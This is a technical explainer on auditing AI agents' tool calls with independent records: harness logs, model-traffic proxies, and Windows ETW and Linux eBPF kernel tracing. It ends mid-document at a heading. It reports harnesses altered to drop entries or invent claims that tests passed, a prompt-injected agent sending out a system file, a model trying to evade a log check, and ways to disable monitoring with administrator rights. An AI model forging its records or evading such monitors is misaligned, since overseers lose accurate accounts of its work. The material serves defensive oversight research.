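# Tamper-resistant audit logs of AI agents' tool calls from Windows and Linux system tracing

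## How a tool call becomes operating-system activity

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called the harness, that lets it act on a computer, for instance by running commands or editing files. The model produces only text. The harness passes messages to the model, carries out the actions requested in that text and usually keeps the log. Each structured request for an action is a tool call. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. An audit log is one people consult afterwards to establish who did what.

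The log that the harness writes, the harness record, is usually the only account of an agent's run, so an auditor who doubts the harness has nothing to check it against. The operating system can supply a second account. On Windows, Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) carries events from the components that emit them to the programs that read them. On Linux, eBPF runs small, pre-checked programs in the operating system's kernel when chosen events occur. If a component that neither the agent nor the harness can interfere with collects these events, they form an independent record. An auditor can compare it with the harness record and with the stored decisions about what the agent was allowed to do. The comparison is difficult because the two records describe the same run in different terms.

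### One request to run the tests

Take a constructed example. A developer working on Linux asks a coding agent to run the test suite of a small Python project. The mechanics here follow Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a tool through which the company's Claude models request commands. The model answers with a block of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
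  "id": "toolu_example01",
  "name": "bash",
  "input": {"command": "pytest"}
}
```

No test has run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the block, applies any permission rules it has, and sends the text `pytest` to a shell, a program that reads commands and starts other programs.

The harness and the shell are both processes, which are running programs that each have their own memory and an identifying number. Each process belongs to a user account, which the operating system checks before it lets the process open a file or stop another process. Neither process can access the disk or the network directly, so both make system calls to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The Linux man-pages entry *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux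 kernel".

To run the tests, the shell makes a system call that creates a child process, at first a near-copy of the shell. The child then calls `execve`, which replaces its program with the one named in the command. Pytest is a Python program, so the kernel loads the Python interpreter, which opens its own libraries, then pytest's, then the project's test files. If a test runs Git to look up a version number, Git runs as a grandchild of the shell. Pytest also writes a few cache files, including a list of the tests that failed. When pytest finishes, its process ends with an exit code, a small integer that by convention is 0 for success; pytest uses 1 when the tests ran and some failed. The kernel passes this code to the parent process, here the shell.

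```
harness        process 4100
└─ bash        process 4127   (running since the session began)
   └─ pytest   process 4310   exit code 1
      └─ git   process 4318   exit code 0
```

This tree of which process started which is the process lineage.

The result returned to the model leaves out some of what happened. In Anthropic's sample code, the harness keeps one bash process running for the whole session and has it print a unique marker line after each command to show that the command has finished. The harness then returns the text printed before the marker, under the id of the original request. The exit code never leaves the shell, so if two tests fail, the model learns this only because pytest prints it. A more careful harness could get the code from the shell, and many presumably do, but the sample shows how easily a harness can lack information that the kernel had.

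### Who could record it

This path can involve four parties. The example leaves out one of them, the tool server, which is a separate program that offers tools to the harness, often over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server would be involved if the harness asked one to run the tests instead of using its own shell.

| Recorder | What it could capture in principle | What it would miss |
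|---|---|---|
| Model provider, or a proxy on the network path | The request for `pytest` and the text that came back | Whether any program ran |
| Harness | The request, the permission decision, the command as sent, the output and the timing | What pytest and Git did once they were running |
| Tool server, where there is one | The requests that reached it and its own work on them | The conversation, and calls to other tools |
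| Operating system | Processes, files opened and written, network connections, exit codes | The request and the reason for it |

The provider can easily record the conversation because its interface is stateless, so the harness resends the earlier messages, including tool results, with each request. A proxy can record the same text if it can decrypt the traffic. But both get all their information about execution from the harness, so if the harness returns the wrong output, their records will be wrong too.

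System tracing on the developer's machine can record only what runs on that machine, which excludes tools that the provider runs itself. Anthropic, for example, executes web searches and some code on its own servers. The provider can observe that work directly, but a trace of the developer's kernel would show little more than a network connection.

The harness could record the most about the call itself, but it often records much less than it could. Anthropic's documentation for the bash tool suggests a simple wrapper that logs each command before it runs and the first 200 characters of its output afterwards. Logging the command first is sensible because a command that hangs still leaves a record. The 200-character limit works less well for the test suite. Pytest prints a banner and version details first and its summary of failures last, so the log of a failed run would probably contain the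 banner and no results.

Many harnesses can also export their records through OpenTelemetry, a common format for software logs, measurements and traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define an entry for the execution of a tool and recommend including the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and the result are optional, and the conventions warn that they may contain sensitive information. The entry's status is still "Development".

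Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows a similar policy. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it exports nothing to an organisation's own collector until somebody turns the export on. Each completed tool call then produces an event recording the call's id, its duration, whether it succeeded and where the permission came from. The event includes the text of the command only if the administrator sets a further option. With the basic settings, an auditor could see that a Bash call took four seconds, but not that it ran `pytest`. There are good privacy reasons for this choice, but it leaves little to compare with other records. Microsoft, by contrast, documents an Azure incident-handling agent that automatically logs the input and output of every tool call, in start and end events that share a call identifier.

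A harness may also pass events to an outside program. Cursor, a coding tool, can call a script at set points, such as before a shell command runs. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes one software company's script, about 280 lines long, that recorded the time, user, machine and command for each event. It collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in roughly two months. This is still a harness record, because Cursor controls when the script is called and supplies what it writes down.

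Elastic's description also shows that security software on the machine cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's, because the agent runs under the developer's account, inside processes the developer launched. Elastic acknowledges that on macOS the log file's owner can write to it until a separate program sends the entries to a central store.

Elastic counted more than 300 different MCP servers in use among its staff, 86% of them with only one or two users. An audit trail built from those servers' logs would depend on hundreds of separate decisions by different developers about what to record.

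A system-level tool working alone cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one, because both appear as a process writing a file (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *AgentSight*, the paper that describes this problem, presents a Linux monitor built on eBPF that also captures the agent's conversation. The monitor reads the text on the machine at the point where the agent's software encrypts and decrypts it, then joins this stream with the record of system activity. The two streams have to be joined because recorders of the same run do disagree, as measurements on Windows show.

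### Why one call produces many events

A single command like `pytest` reaches the kernel as many small operations, such as opening, reading and closing files or starting processes. An interpreted program produces more of these operations because it opens its libraries one file at a time before it begins its own work, and each child process goes through its own start-up.

The number of events in an audit log depends on what the recorder logs. In the example, logging only program starts would produce two entries, pytest and Git, while logging every file opened would produce hundreds. In a security test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent cloned and built a C project and, misled by a hidden instruction on a web page, also sent a system file to an outside server. Their monitor used process lineage to keep only events from the agent and its descendants. It captured 521 events, which its software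 merged into 37. A separate run with six cooperating agents left 3,153 events even after merging.

A tool call can also leave no event in a recorder that watches only process starts. For example, the command `cd /tmp`, which changes the working directory, is built into the shell and starts no process. A count of system events is therefore a poor guide to the number of tool calls, since it can be too high or too low.

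### Why the two records share no identifier

The request to run the tests carried the id `toolu_example01`. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the id is used to match results with requests later in the conversation. The harness keeps the id for that purpose and sends the shell only the word `pytest`. The kernel's data on the process consists of its process ID (4310), its parent's process ID (4127), a start time and a user account, so it shares no field with the tool call.

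An auditor therefore has to infer which tool call, if any, caused a system event, which is called attribution. Zheng and colleagues use three clues: process lineage, closeness in time to the model's response, and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both the response and a system call. In the example, all three would indicate the same tool call. They would help less if the agent had left a program from an earlier call running in the background of the same shell, because that program's events would occur during the test run and come from the same branch of the process tree.

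Claude Code is a partial exception. It has a tracing feature, in beta and off by default, that puts a label for the current tool execution in an environment variable of the shell processes it starts. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a process can pass to its children. Claude Code's trace records the same label with the tool call's id, so a recorder that captured the variable could match a shell process to its tool call.

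That helps with honest bookkeeping, but it is weak evidence, partly because the label comes from the harness, which is the party under examination. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* leaves each application responsible for passing the label to the processes it starts, and warns that any code within a process can generally read it. A long-lived shell like the one in the example receives its environment only once, when it starts, so a label set then would cover every later call unless the harness changed it each time.

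### What the auditor has to trust

Any record must also stay unaltered in storage, and the basic tool for checking this is the cryptographic hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same hash in a practical amount of time. Someone who stores a log's hash today can recompute it next month, and if the two hashes differ, the log has changed.

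Elastic applied the idea to its recording script. On machines that Elastic could not manage directly, the command that Cursor ran began by comparing the installed script's SHA-256 hash with an expected value, and replaced the script if they differed. The check was useful because the expected hash came from a central console. A hash stored beside the file it protects, under the same account, offers little protection because anyone who can rewrite the file can also rewrite the hash. A hash also cannot correct a log that was false when the harness wrote it.

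An audit has to start from a component that the agent cannot control. We assume throughout that the agent and the harness may be wrong or compromised, and that the kernel and a privileged collector can be trusted. The collector is the program that receives and stores the kernel's events, and it runs under an account that the agent's processes cannot control. Often the problem will be an ordinary error, such as truncated output or an option nobody switched on. But the agent may also have followed instructions hidden in a web page, or somebody may have altered the harness. In either case, an auditor has to check the harness's record. The record is still indispensable because the kernel's events contain neither the request nor its id.

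Trust in the kernel is a fairly demanding working assumption. An agent with administrator rights can normally stop or reconfigure monitoring, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in calling the boundaries they monitor "tamper-proof" when an agent has those rights. Elastic acknowledges that a developer with the same rights can remove its own system's recording script. Even without tampering, a collector may lose events or may not have been configured to record the ones that mattered. Later sections test the assumption against each of these problems.

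## Why a harness's own log cannot confirm itself

When the harness's log is the only record of a run, an auditor can at best establish that nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. Sealing the log, for instance with a hash or a digital signature, fixes its contents but doesn't test whether they were true or complete to begin with. A person or model who reads the log later has nothing else to compare it with. Checking whether it is true and complete therefore requires a second record, written by something other than the harness.

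The problem also affects people who evaluate agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, argues that final benchmark scores can mislead, for example when an agent has found a shortcut, and that evaluators should analyse agents' logs systematically. If they do, any omissions or errors in the harness's log will carry over into their analysis.

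### What makes a record independent

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) calls a writer independent if it accurately records what passes through it and the party under audit can neither control it nor alter or forge its entries. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The agent keeps a signed log, which passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. The gateway's list is independent because the agent can neither send an external email without the gateway nor edit the list afterwards. However, the list does not show who sent the fourth email, since a person could have used the same account.

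A log's reliability depends on where the recorder gets its information as well as on who stores it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a design for producing signed evidence of agents' work, describes two ways to attach a collector. A hook-based collector subscribes to events that the harness emits. A proxy collector sits on the path of the model and tool calls and records what passes, whether or not the harness emits anything. The design keeps the log store and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools, which stops the agent from rewriting the log. But if the log is built from hooks, a faulty harness could still fail to emit an event or emit a false one.

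An auditor therefore has to judge a log's independence separately for each fact. A proxy's log is first-hand evidence of which command the model requested, but only second-hand evidence of whether the tests passed.

### What a seal leaves open

Zhao gives a short proof that sealing a log cannot establish that it is complete. Suppose a firm claims that every action its agent took in March was permitted, and consider two versions of March. In one, the claim is true. In the other, which is otherwise identical, the agent also took a forbidden action that the harness left out of its log. Both versions produce the same log, with the same hashes and signatures. A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both, so a rule that is never wrong cannot return "supported". The proof still holds if an outside party keeps a copy of the log's latest hash, because that hash covers only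 the entries the harness submitted.

The claim is easier to contradict than to confirm, because one well-documented forbidden action is enough, no matter how many other entries are missing. Zhao's model, however, assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. If a harness can also invent entries, sealing is no more useful than before, and an entry from the harness no longer proves that an action took place.

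Numbering log entries can reveal omissions, because a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for recording multi-agent systems in which recorders outside the agents number every entry on each channel they watch. According to the paper, the guarantee that a missing entry will leave a gap covers only the watched channels. It would also fail if the harness did the numbering, because the harness could skip an event before numbering it and leave no gap.

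*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas by running five coding harnesses (aider, Cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) on fourteen bug-fixing tasks. Eight tasks used small new projects that recreated faults from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in Python projects. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5 and the next 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, with two attempts at each task on each harness. A third set of 84 runs used GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. No run lasted longer than seven minutes.

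In 28 further runs, the researchers modified aider so that it wrote a false record while it worked. In half of them it left out the model's first reply, and in the other half it added a paragraph the model had never written, stating that every test passed. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, covered the record and verified in all 28 runs. A separate program computed the hashes correctly as the record grew, but this didn't help because the text was already false when it was hashed.

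Records can also be incomplete when nobody has interfered with them. In the third set, the model sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, across 19 of 28 runs, were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had refused 21 because the model requested several actions at once and 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. Since SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, the omissions probably hid little or no activity on the machine, but they did hide what the agent had tried to do. SWE-agent reported the refusals to the model, so the model had information about its own run that an auditor would lack.

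Across the three sets, 33 of 365 unaltered records contained a gap or a mislabelled entry that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them and aider the other two, so the rate depends heavily on the harness.

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, mostly in versions from August 2026. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three partly met this standard by keeping a lasting audit log, but outsiders had to trust the harness for its accuracy. Fourteen either kept no durable record of the session or rewrote or deleted their record in normal operation. The survey leaves out Claude Code, whose source is not public. Language models scored the frameworks and had to cite files and line numbers. A second vendor's model also found no framework that met the standard.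 People re-judged 33 of the survey's scores, but those scores were for other properties, so this finding rests mainly on the models' reading of the code.

### What readers can tell from the record alone

A careful reader might still notice something wrong with a false record. To test this, the researchers gave three models records from the first 140 runs, along with two files that the benchmark had written: the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code.

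A harness record is worth reading because it helped models identify what went wrong in a run. With the record, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the underlying fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%.

The readers were much worse at recognising false records. The researchers altered copies of 115 records by removing, rewriting or adding one entry in each, then asked the readers whether the record they saw had been altered. Twenty volunteers judged the same copies. Three volunteers judged each copy, and the majority answer counted.

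| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine records. Even Sonnet's 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice, because if one record in a hundred were false, more than 90% of the records Sonnet flagged would be genuine.

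The type of alteration matters too. Two of the models read the records from the modified aider, mixed with honest aider records, and had to say whether each was faithful. Sonnet rejected all 14 records with the invented paragraph about passing tests. That paragraph described a test run, but the record contained no output from it, so the record was inconsistent. The records with a missing reply had no such inconsistency. Sonnet rejected 7 of those 14 and 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest records than of the incomplete ones.

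The second premise therefore needs a small qualification, because a reader can compare parts of a record, and a stronger model might do this better than the models tested. But if an omission leaves the rest of the record consistent, the text contains no sign of it. Readers also have to be looking for problems. When the researchers asked Sonnet only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

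The models also overrated their evidence. They had to cite passages for their answers and label each one as corroborated or as the agent's own account. The researchers then classified the same passages by a fixed rule, according to who had written them. In one record, a tool's output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then reported this as "All checks pass". The rule counts only the tool's output as corroboration. Sonnet labeled 87% of its citations as corroborated, but only 69% qualified under the rule. For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%. Even the rule is generous, because it accepts tool output that the harness wrote down. Only 16 to 22% of the citations pointed to text the harness had not written, all of it in the benchmark's two files.

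### Comparing two records in both directions

A harness cannot do its job without calling the model and acting on the computer, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points. A logging proxy stored every request to the model and every reply. Another recorder logged the processes that started and the files that changed on the computer. A third program copied the harness's own log as it grew, which would expose any later edit. All of this went into the ledger, the researchers' name for a database outside the harness. Zheng and colleagues had already run a kernel-level recorder alongside coding agents, but had not measured how well an outside record exposes errors in the harness's own log.

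To compare the two records, a step called reconciliation, the software first splits the harness record into units. Each unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. The software then looks for units in the ledger that are missing from the harness record, which are omissions, and for units in the harness record that have no counterpart in the ledger, which are inventions or rewritten entries. Finally, it discards findings on a short list of exemptions, which covers text that a harness may properly write itself.

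Take the request to run `pytest` from the previous section, and suppose that the harness wrote a bad record of the session:

| Logged by the proxy | Harness record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests `pytest` | Model requests `pytest` | None |
| Harness returns "2 failed, 5 passed" | Tool output: "7 passed" | One output missing, another unaccounted for |
| Model asks to read `config.py` | No entry | Request missing |
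| No entry | Model: "I re-ran the tests and they all pass" | Text the model never sent |

Neither check can replace the other. On the 28 records from the modified aider, the first check found all 14 missing replies but none of the 14 invented paragraphs, and the second did the reverse.

Financial auditors have long made the same distinction. They test whether recorded events happened (occurrence) separately from whether every event was recorded (completeness). The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, tells them in *AS 1105* to test either the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces or the company's controls over them. Zhao points out that a company's accounts can be compared with confirmations from third parties, whereas an agent's log normally has no outside counterpart to test against.

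### Alterations found and false alarms

An auditor normally has one copy of a record and has never seen it before, so the most useful tests are those that withheld the unaltered original from the software. The last column below shows how many genuine records the software wrongly flagged as containing invented or rewritten text.

| Records | Alterations found | Genuine records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
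| Second set (DeepSeek) | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 with all exemptions |
| Third set (GPT-5.5), all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Cline and opencode, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The two false-alarm figures for the second set differ so much because runs commonly end with a tool output that the harness records but never sends back to the model, so the output never passes through the proxy. The researchers had exempted this case for one record format, and after reading the new records they extended the exemption to two more. The change was reasonable, but anyone can reduce false alarms by exempting whatever just caused them, so the single remaining false alarm is weak evidence of how the method would perform on records the researchers had not seen.

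The third set is a fairer test because the researchers published the rules and exemptions to their repository before the first run. The software wrongly flagged none of the 84 genuine records, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. When the researchers compared 199 genuine records with the ledger of a different task's run, the software flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

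The column for false alarms does not include omissions. In the third set, the software also reported missing units in 15 of the 84 genuine records. All 15 reports were correct, because SWE-agent had refused those tool calls and not saved them. The discrepancies might still have suggested tampering, so an auditor would have had to investigate them, and would have found only incomplete logging by the harness.

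Each record format needs its own splitting rule, which took 15 to 26 lines of code in this study, and a mistake in that rule can ruin the comparison. Opencode stores its record in a database, and the omission script that the researchers had registered in advance could not read the exported text properly, so it found only 3 of the 8 omissions. They found all 8 after decoding the export correctly. The table's total of 52 relies on that later fix and would have been 47 with the original script.

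A model that knew the check's rules tried to add false entries that would evade them. The original check caught 65 of 100 attempts over two rounds. A version repaired after the first round caught all 50 attempts in the second.

These results are strong, but one team ran all the tasks, and none lasted more than seven minutes. A coding agent that works for a day would produce a far longer record, which might include summaries of earlier conversation and entries from several agents writing at once. The study did not test the splitting rules on such records.

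### What the operating-system events contributed

Almost all of these detections came from the logged model traffic. Both checks compare text that passed between the harness and the model. They do not compare process starts or file changes with the harness records, because those records contained no matching entries. The 109 and the 64 are therefore evidence for putting a proxy on the model connection, but they provide little evidence about system tracing.

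A proxy cannot help when the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its record, because the proxy logs that information too and the two records agree. Dai and colleagues built this case with a modified mini-SWE-agent, which reported a failing test as a pass to both the model and the record. They ran it once on each of the 14 tasks. Eleven runs had a failing result to misreport, and checking the exit code of the test process exposed the false report in all 11. The same check raised no alarm on 14 ordinary runs.

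The check used two rules. First, the exit code the harness recorded for a step had to match the process's actual exit code. Second, if the harness recorded a passing test run, the test program in that step must not have exited with a failure code. The second rule would apply in the `pytest` example, where the harness never received an exit code but the kernel had recorded a 1.

The exit codes came from `strace`, a standard Linux diagnostic tool that traces the system calls of a program and its child processes. The researchers did not collect them through eBPF or run the experiment on Windows. Their result is good evidence that exit codes can expose a false test report, but it does not show how reliably eBPF or ETW would deliver those codes on a busy machine.

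An exit code can show that the tests failed, but not which ones failed or what they printed. A harness could therefore replace one failing test's name with another's in the final output, and neither the proxy nor the exit code would reveal the change. One of the two alterations missed in the third set changed "failed" to "passed" in a final output. An exit-code check could have caught that alteration, but the checks behind the 64 detections did not include one.

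Some evidence suggests that people could make wider use of system events. The researchers gave their three model readers the sandbox's own capture of each run instead of the harness record. This capture contained process and file events and the harness's terminal output. Sonnet named the fault in 86% of runs, compared with 91% with the harness record, and the other two models' rates fell by 4 and 8 percentage points. But the readers still had the benchmark's two files, which alone were enough for Sonnet to reach 64%, and the terminal output still came from the harness, so it is unclear how much the process and file events added by themselves.

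Giving a reader more records can make its conclusions less accurate. In two of the runs with misreported tests, the fault remained at the end. Sonnet recognised this from the harness record alone, but it reported both faults as fixed when it also received the ledger, which repeated the false test output. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor should still mark which ledger entries come from direct observation and which only repeat what the harness sent.

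### Keeping the second record out of the harness's reach

In the earlier runs, the harness inherited a database login that would have let it add entries to the ledger. None of the five harnesses did so, but the ledger's independence in those runs depended on their not using that access. For the third set, the researchers gave the two writers separate database accounts and ran each harness in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a process its own restricted view of the network. The only way out was through the logging proxy, and no connection that bypassed it succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

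The operator, who runs the sandbox and owns the database, could still rewrite the ledger. An auditor who does not trust the operator needs a record held by someone else, and the model provider may have one. The researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the third set. Every copy matched the proxy's byte for byte, and both checks gave the same findings when run on the provider's copies.

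Such copies may not always be available. For the later runs with Cline and opencode, which receive replies as a continuous stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The researchers also fetched the third set's copies within a day of the runs, so an auditor who arrives months later might find nothing. Like the proxy's log, the provider's copies would not have exposed the misreported tests.

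An auditor should also obtain the provider's copies directly from the provider, because a file that the operator hands over is only as trustworthy as the operator. This applies to agents the same principle that covers electronic information a company received from outside and passes on. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor should find out where such information came from before relying on it.

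## Tracing tool calls on Windows

In the experiment on misreported tests, a Linux diagnostic tool provided the exit codes that exposed the false reports. On Windows, the obvious source of exit codes is Event Tracing for Windows (ETW). Microsoft built ETW for debugging and finding performance problems, so its events contain nothing about agents or tool calls. But ETW can record every program that starts on the machine, so an auditor can check much of what a harness reports about the commands it ran.

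### How an event reaches a trace file

Microsoft's *About Event Tracing* distinguishes three roles. A provider produces events, a controller starts and stops trace sessions and chooses which providers feed them, and a consumer reads the events, either live or from a file. One program can fill more than one role. A session is a set of memory buffers with settings such as a name, a file location and timestamp resolution. Windows can run up to 64 sessions at once, according to Microsoft's *Event Tracing Sessions*.

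Suppose the developer from the earlier example works on Windows, and a collector is already running when the agent asks for `pytest`. News of the new process reaches the collector in five steps:

1. Before the run, the collector acts as a controller. It starts a session and turns on process events.
2. The shell asks the kernel to start pytest. The kernel creates the process and, because process events are on, produces an event describing it.
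3. ETW reserves space in the buffer of the processor that is running this code, and copies in the event's header and data.
4. When the buffer is full, ETW writes it to a trace file, which normally has the extension `.etl`, or passes it to a live consumer.
5. The collector, now acting as a consumer, decodes the event with the help of a published description of its fields.

Microsoft's *Sessions* explains that the kernel manages the buffers and gives each processor its own. Events from one command can therefore be in several buffers, and ETW sorts them by time when it delivers them.

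The kernel's control of the buffers also helps an auditor when a harness crashes. The harness may lose log lines it had not yet saved, but the events in ETW's buffers survive. Microsoft's *Instrumenting Your Code with ETW* describes tracing as "immune to app crashes and hangs". ETW can still lose events for other reasons, and Microsoft's *ETW* warns that delivery is not guaranteed.

A provider generally produces no events until a controller enables it, so Windows can have many providers with little overhead. The security consultancy Trail of Bits counted nearly 1,200 on one machine for *ETW internals for security research and forensics*. The most useful one for auditing tool calls is the kernel provider. Its events traditionally go to a reserved session called the NT Kernel Logger, which records a predefined set of kernel events that the controller selects with flags.

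Only one NT Kernel Logger session can exist at a time, and a collector that tries to start it while another tool is using it gets an error, according to Microsoft's *Configuring and Starting the NT Kernel Logger Session*. This was a serious limitation until Windows 8, which let the kernel provider feed up to eight sessions, two of them reserved by Windows, according to Microsoft's *Configuring and Starting a SystemTraceProvider Session*. A security product and an audit collector can now both receive kernel events on the same machine.

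### What a process event contains

Microsoft's *Process_V2_TypeGroup1 class* lists eight fields for a process event. For the test run, seven of them might contain the following (the numbers are invented):

| Field | When pytest starts | When pytest ends |
|---|---|---|
| Process ID | 4312 | 4312 |
| Parent process ID | 4128 (the shell) | 4128 |
| Session ID | 1 | 1 |
| User account | The developer's | The developer's |
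| Program file | `pytest.exe` | `pytest.exe` |
| Full command line | `pytest` | `pytest` |
| Exit status | 259 | 1 |

The session ID identifies a sign-in session on the computer, not a trace session. The exit status in the start event, 259, is a placeholder that Windows uses for a process that is still running. The real exit code is only in the end event, so a collector that keeps only program starts can't run the exit-code check from the previous section.

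Each event's header also contains a process ID, but a collector has to take the new process's ID from the event's data. Microsoft warns that Windows may log the start of a process in the context of its parent, so the header of pytest's start event could contain 4128, the shell's ID. A collector that relied on the header would then record that the shell had started itself.

A trace sometimes begins after the harness does, so ETW lists every running process when the kernel session starts and again when it ends. A shell that was already open would appear in the first list, and the collector could still place pytest under it in the process tree. A process that started and finished before the session began would not be recorded.

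### How file events differ

Pytest saves its list of failed tests without starting another program, so process events don't record the new file. A collector has to turn on file events as well to record it.

File events are harder to use. Holmwood (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes them as far noisier than process events and points out that the classic ones do not name the file. They refer instead to a file object, the kernel's in-memory structure for an open file. The collector has to enable another kind of event that pairs each object with a name, and keep a table of these pairs. It must update the table constantly, because the kernel can reuse the same memory for another file once the first one closes.

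A classic write event records the position and length of the write but not the text. If an agent said it would add one line to `config.py`, an auditor could use file events to confirm that some process wrote to `config.py` and roughly how much it wrote. To check the line, the auditor would need a copy or a hash of the file from before and after the write.

### Who can start and read a trace

By default, Windows lets administrators, certain system services and members of the Performance Log Users group control trace sessions. But only administrators and services running as LocalSystem, a highly privileged account, can control the NT Kernel Logger, according to Microsoft's *StartTraceA function (evntrace.h)*.

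Similar rules apply to reading events. Under the Windows Vista defaults listed by Geoff Chappell, an independent Windows analyst, the Performance Log Users group could receive a session's events live, but ordinary users could not. A trace file is protected only by its file permissions, so anyone who can open it can read it with standard tools.

These rules make brokered tracing possible, in which a privileged component other than the agent or harness starts the trace and receives its events. On Windows, that component could be a service running as LocalSystem. The agent and harness would run under a standard account that is not in the Performance Log Users group, so they could not stop the session, turn off process events or read the results. The service would start its session before the harness starts and store the events where the harness's account cannot write.

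The harness could instead trace itself, but it would then need administrator rights to use the NT Kernel Logger, and it could start the trace late or turn it off for part of a run. Each event in the file would be genuine, but the harness would control which events were recorded, as it does with a log built from hooks.

Many developers are administrators of their own machines, which weakens this protection. Windows normally gives a program administrator rights only after someone approves a prompt. If the developer approves it for the harness, the agent's commands can inherit those rights and use them to control the trace.

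Even administrators can't normally receive some events. Trail of Bits mentions providers that Windows normally reserves for anti-malware products, which consume security-related sources such as the Threat Intelligence channel. To receive such events, a program normally has to run as a protected process. Windows allows only specially signed code to run in one and stops other programs from tampering with it. The restriction makes sense because an attacker could read these events to learn what the security software can detect, or stop them to avoid detection. However, Origin, the security company where Holmwood works, found that administrator rights alone were enough to interfere with a session marked for such protection.

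Auditing tool calls mostly does not require the reserved providers. The kernel provider supplies process, file and network events to any administrator or LocalSystem service, so an organisation can build a collector without an anti-malware vendor's signature. However, an administrator can stop an unprotected collector more easily than a protected one.

### Why a kernel event is stronger evidence

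ETW carries events from very different sources, and arriving through ETW is no evidence that an event is true. Under the default permissions, every user can register a provider. A harness could register one and emit an event recording that it ran `pytest` and all tests passed. The trace file would then contain the harness's own account in a different format.

The kernel produces a process event when it creates a process. The harness does not have to cooperate, and it cannot edit the event before ETW stores it. Drivers and applications also "cannot log directly to" the kernel's reserved trace session, according to Microsoft's *NT Kernel Logger trace session*. If that session contains a start event for pytest, the event came from the kernel, which created the pytest process.

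A kernel event shows only that Windows started a program with a particular command line, which is text that the parent process supplied. It doesn't show what the program then did. If somebody had changed the project's settings so that pytest skipped two failing tests, the process events would accurately record an ordinary run of `pytest` with exit code 0, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from them that the code worked.

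### One command recorded in three places

Holmwood's experiment, which Origin published in August 2026, compared kernel events with two other records of the same tool calls. It ran Claude Code, versions 2.1.222 to 2.1.228, in a clean Windows virtual machine connected to a real model. A local proxy logged the traffic between the harness and the model. A local receiver stored the events that Claude Code exports through OpenTelemetry, including the optional details about tool calls. The NT Kernel Logger recorded process events. Claude Code had no part in starting the kernel trace, so the tracing was brokered in the sense above, although all three records stayed on one machine.

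The proxy log and the OpenTelemetry events share the tool call's id, so software can join them directly, but ETW events have no field for that id. Holmwood solved this by putting a unique marker in the text of each command, so that it would appear in the command line ETW records. This works well in an experiment because the researcher decides what the agent is asked to run. An auditor of ordinary work has no markers and needs other methods of attribution.

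The software that compared the records gave each case one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | The marker appears in all three records | An ordinary command |
| Diverged | The marker appears in all three, but their contents conflict | A command containing a variable |
| Not executed | The marker appears in the proxy log and OpenTelemetry, but in no process event | A tool that did nothing |
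| Unreported execution | A process started with no matching entry in the other two records | The harness's own commands |

The ordinary command served as a control, and the records agreed. The standard for agreement was lenient, since it required only that the marker appear in all three records, and the recorded commands were not identical. Claude Code had placed the requested command inside a longer script for PowerShell, the standard Windows shell for scripts. The script also set the text encoding, passed on the exit code and saved the name of the current folder to a temporary file. Only ETW recorded this longer version. The OpenTelemetry event is named "tool_result", but it contained the command the model had requested, not the one that ran.

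This wrapper is harmless and probably necessary, but it means an auditor cannot reconcile the two records by looking for identical command lines. The command lines will differ on every call, even when the harness logs its calls accurately.

### Where the records disagreed

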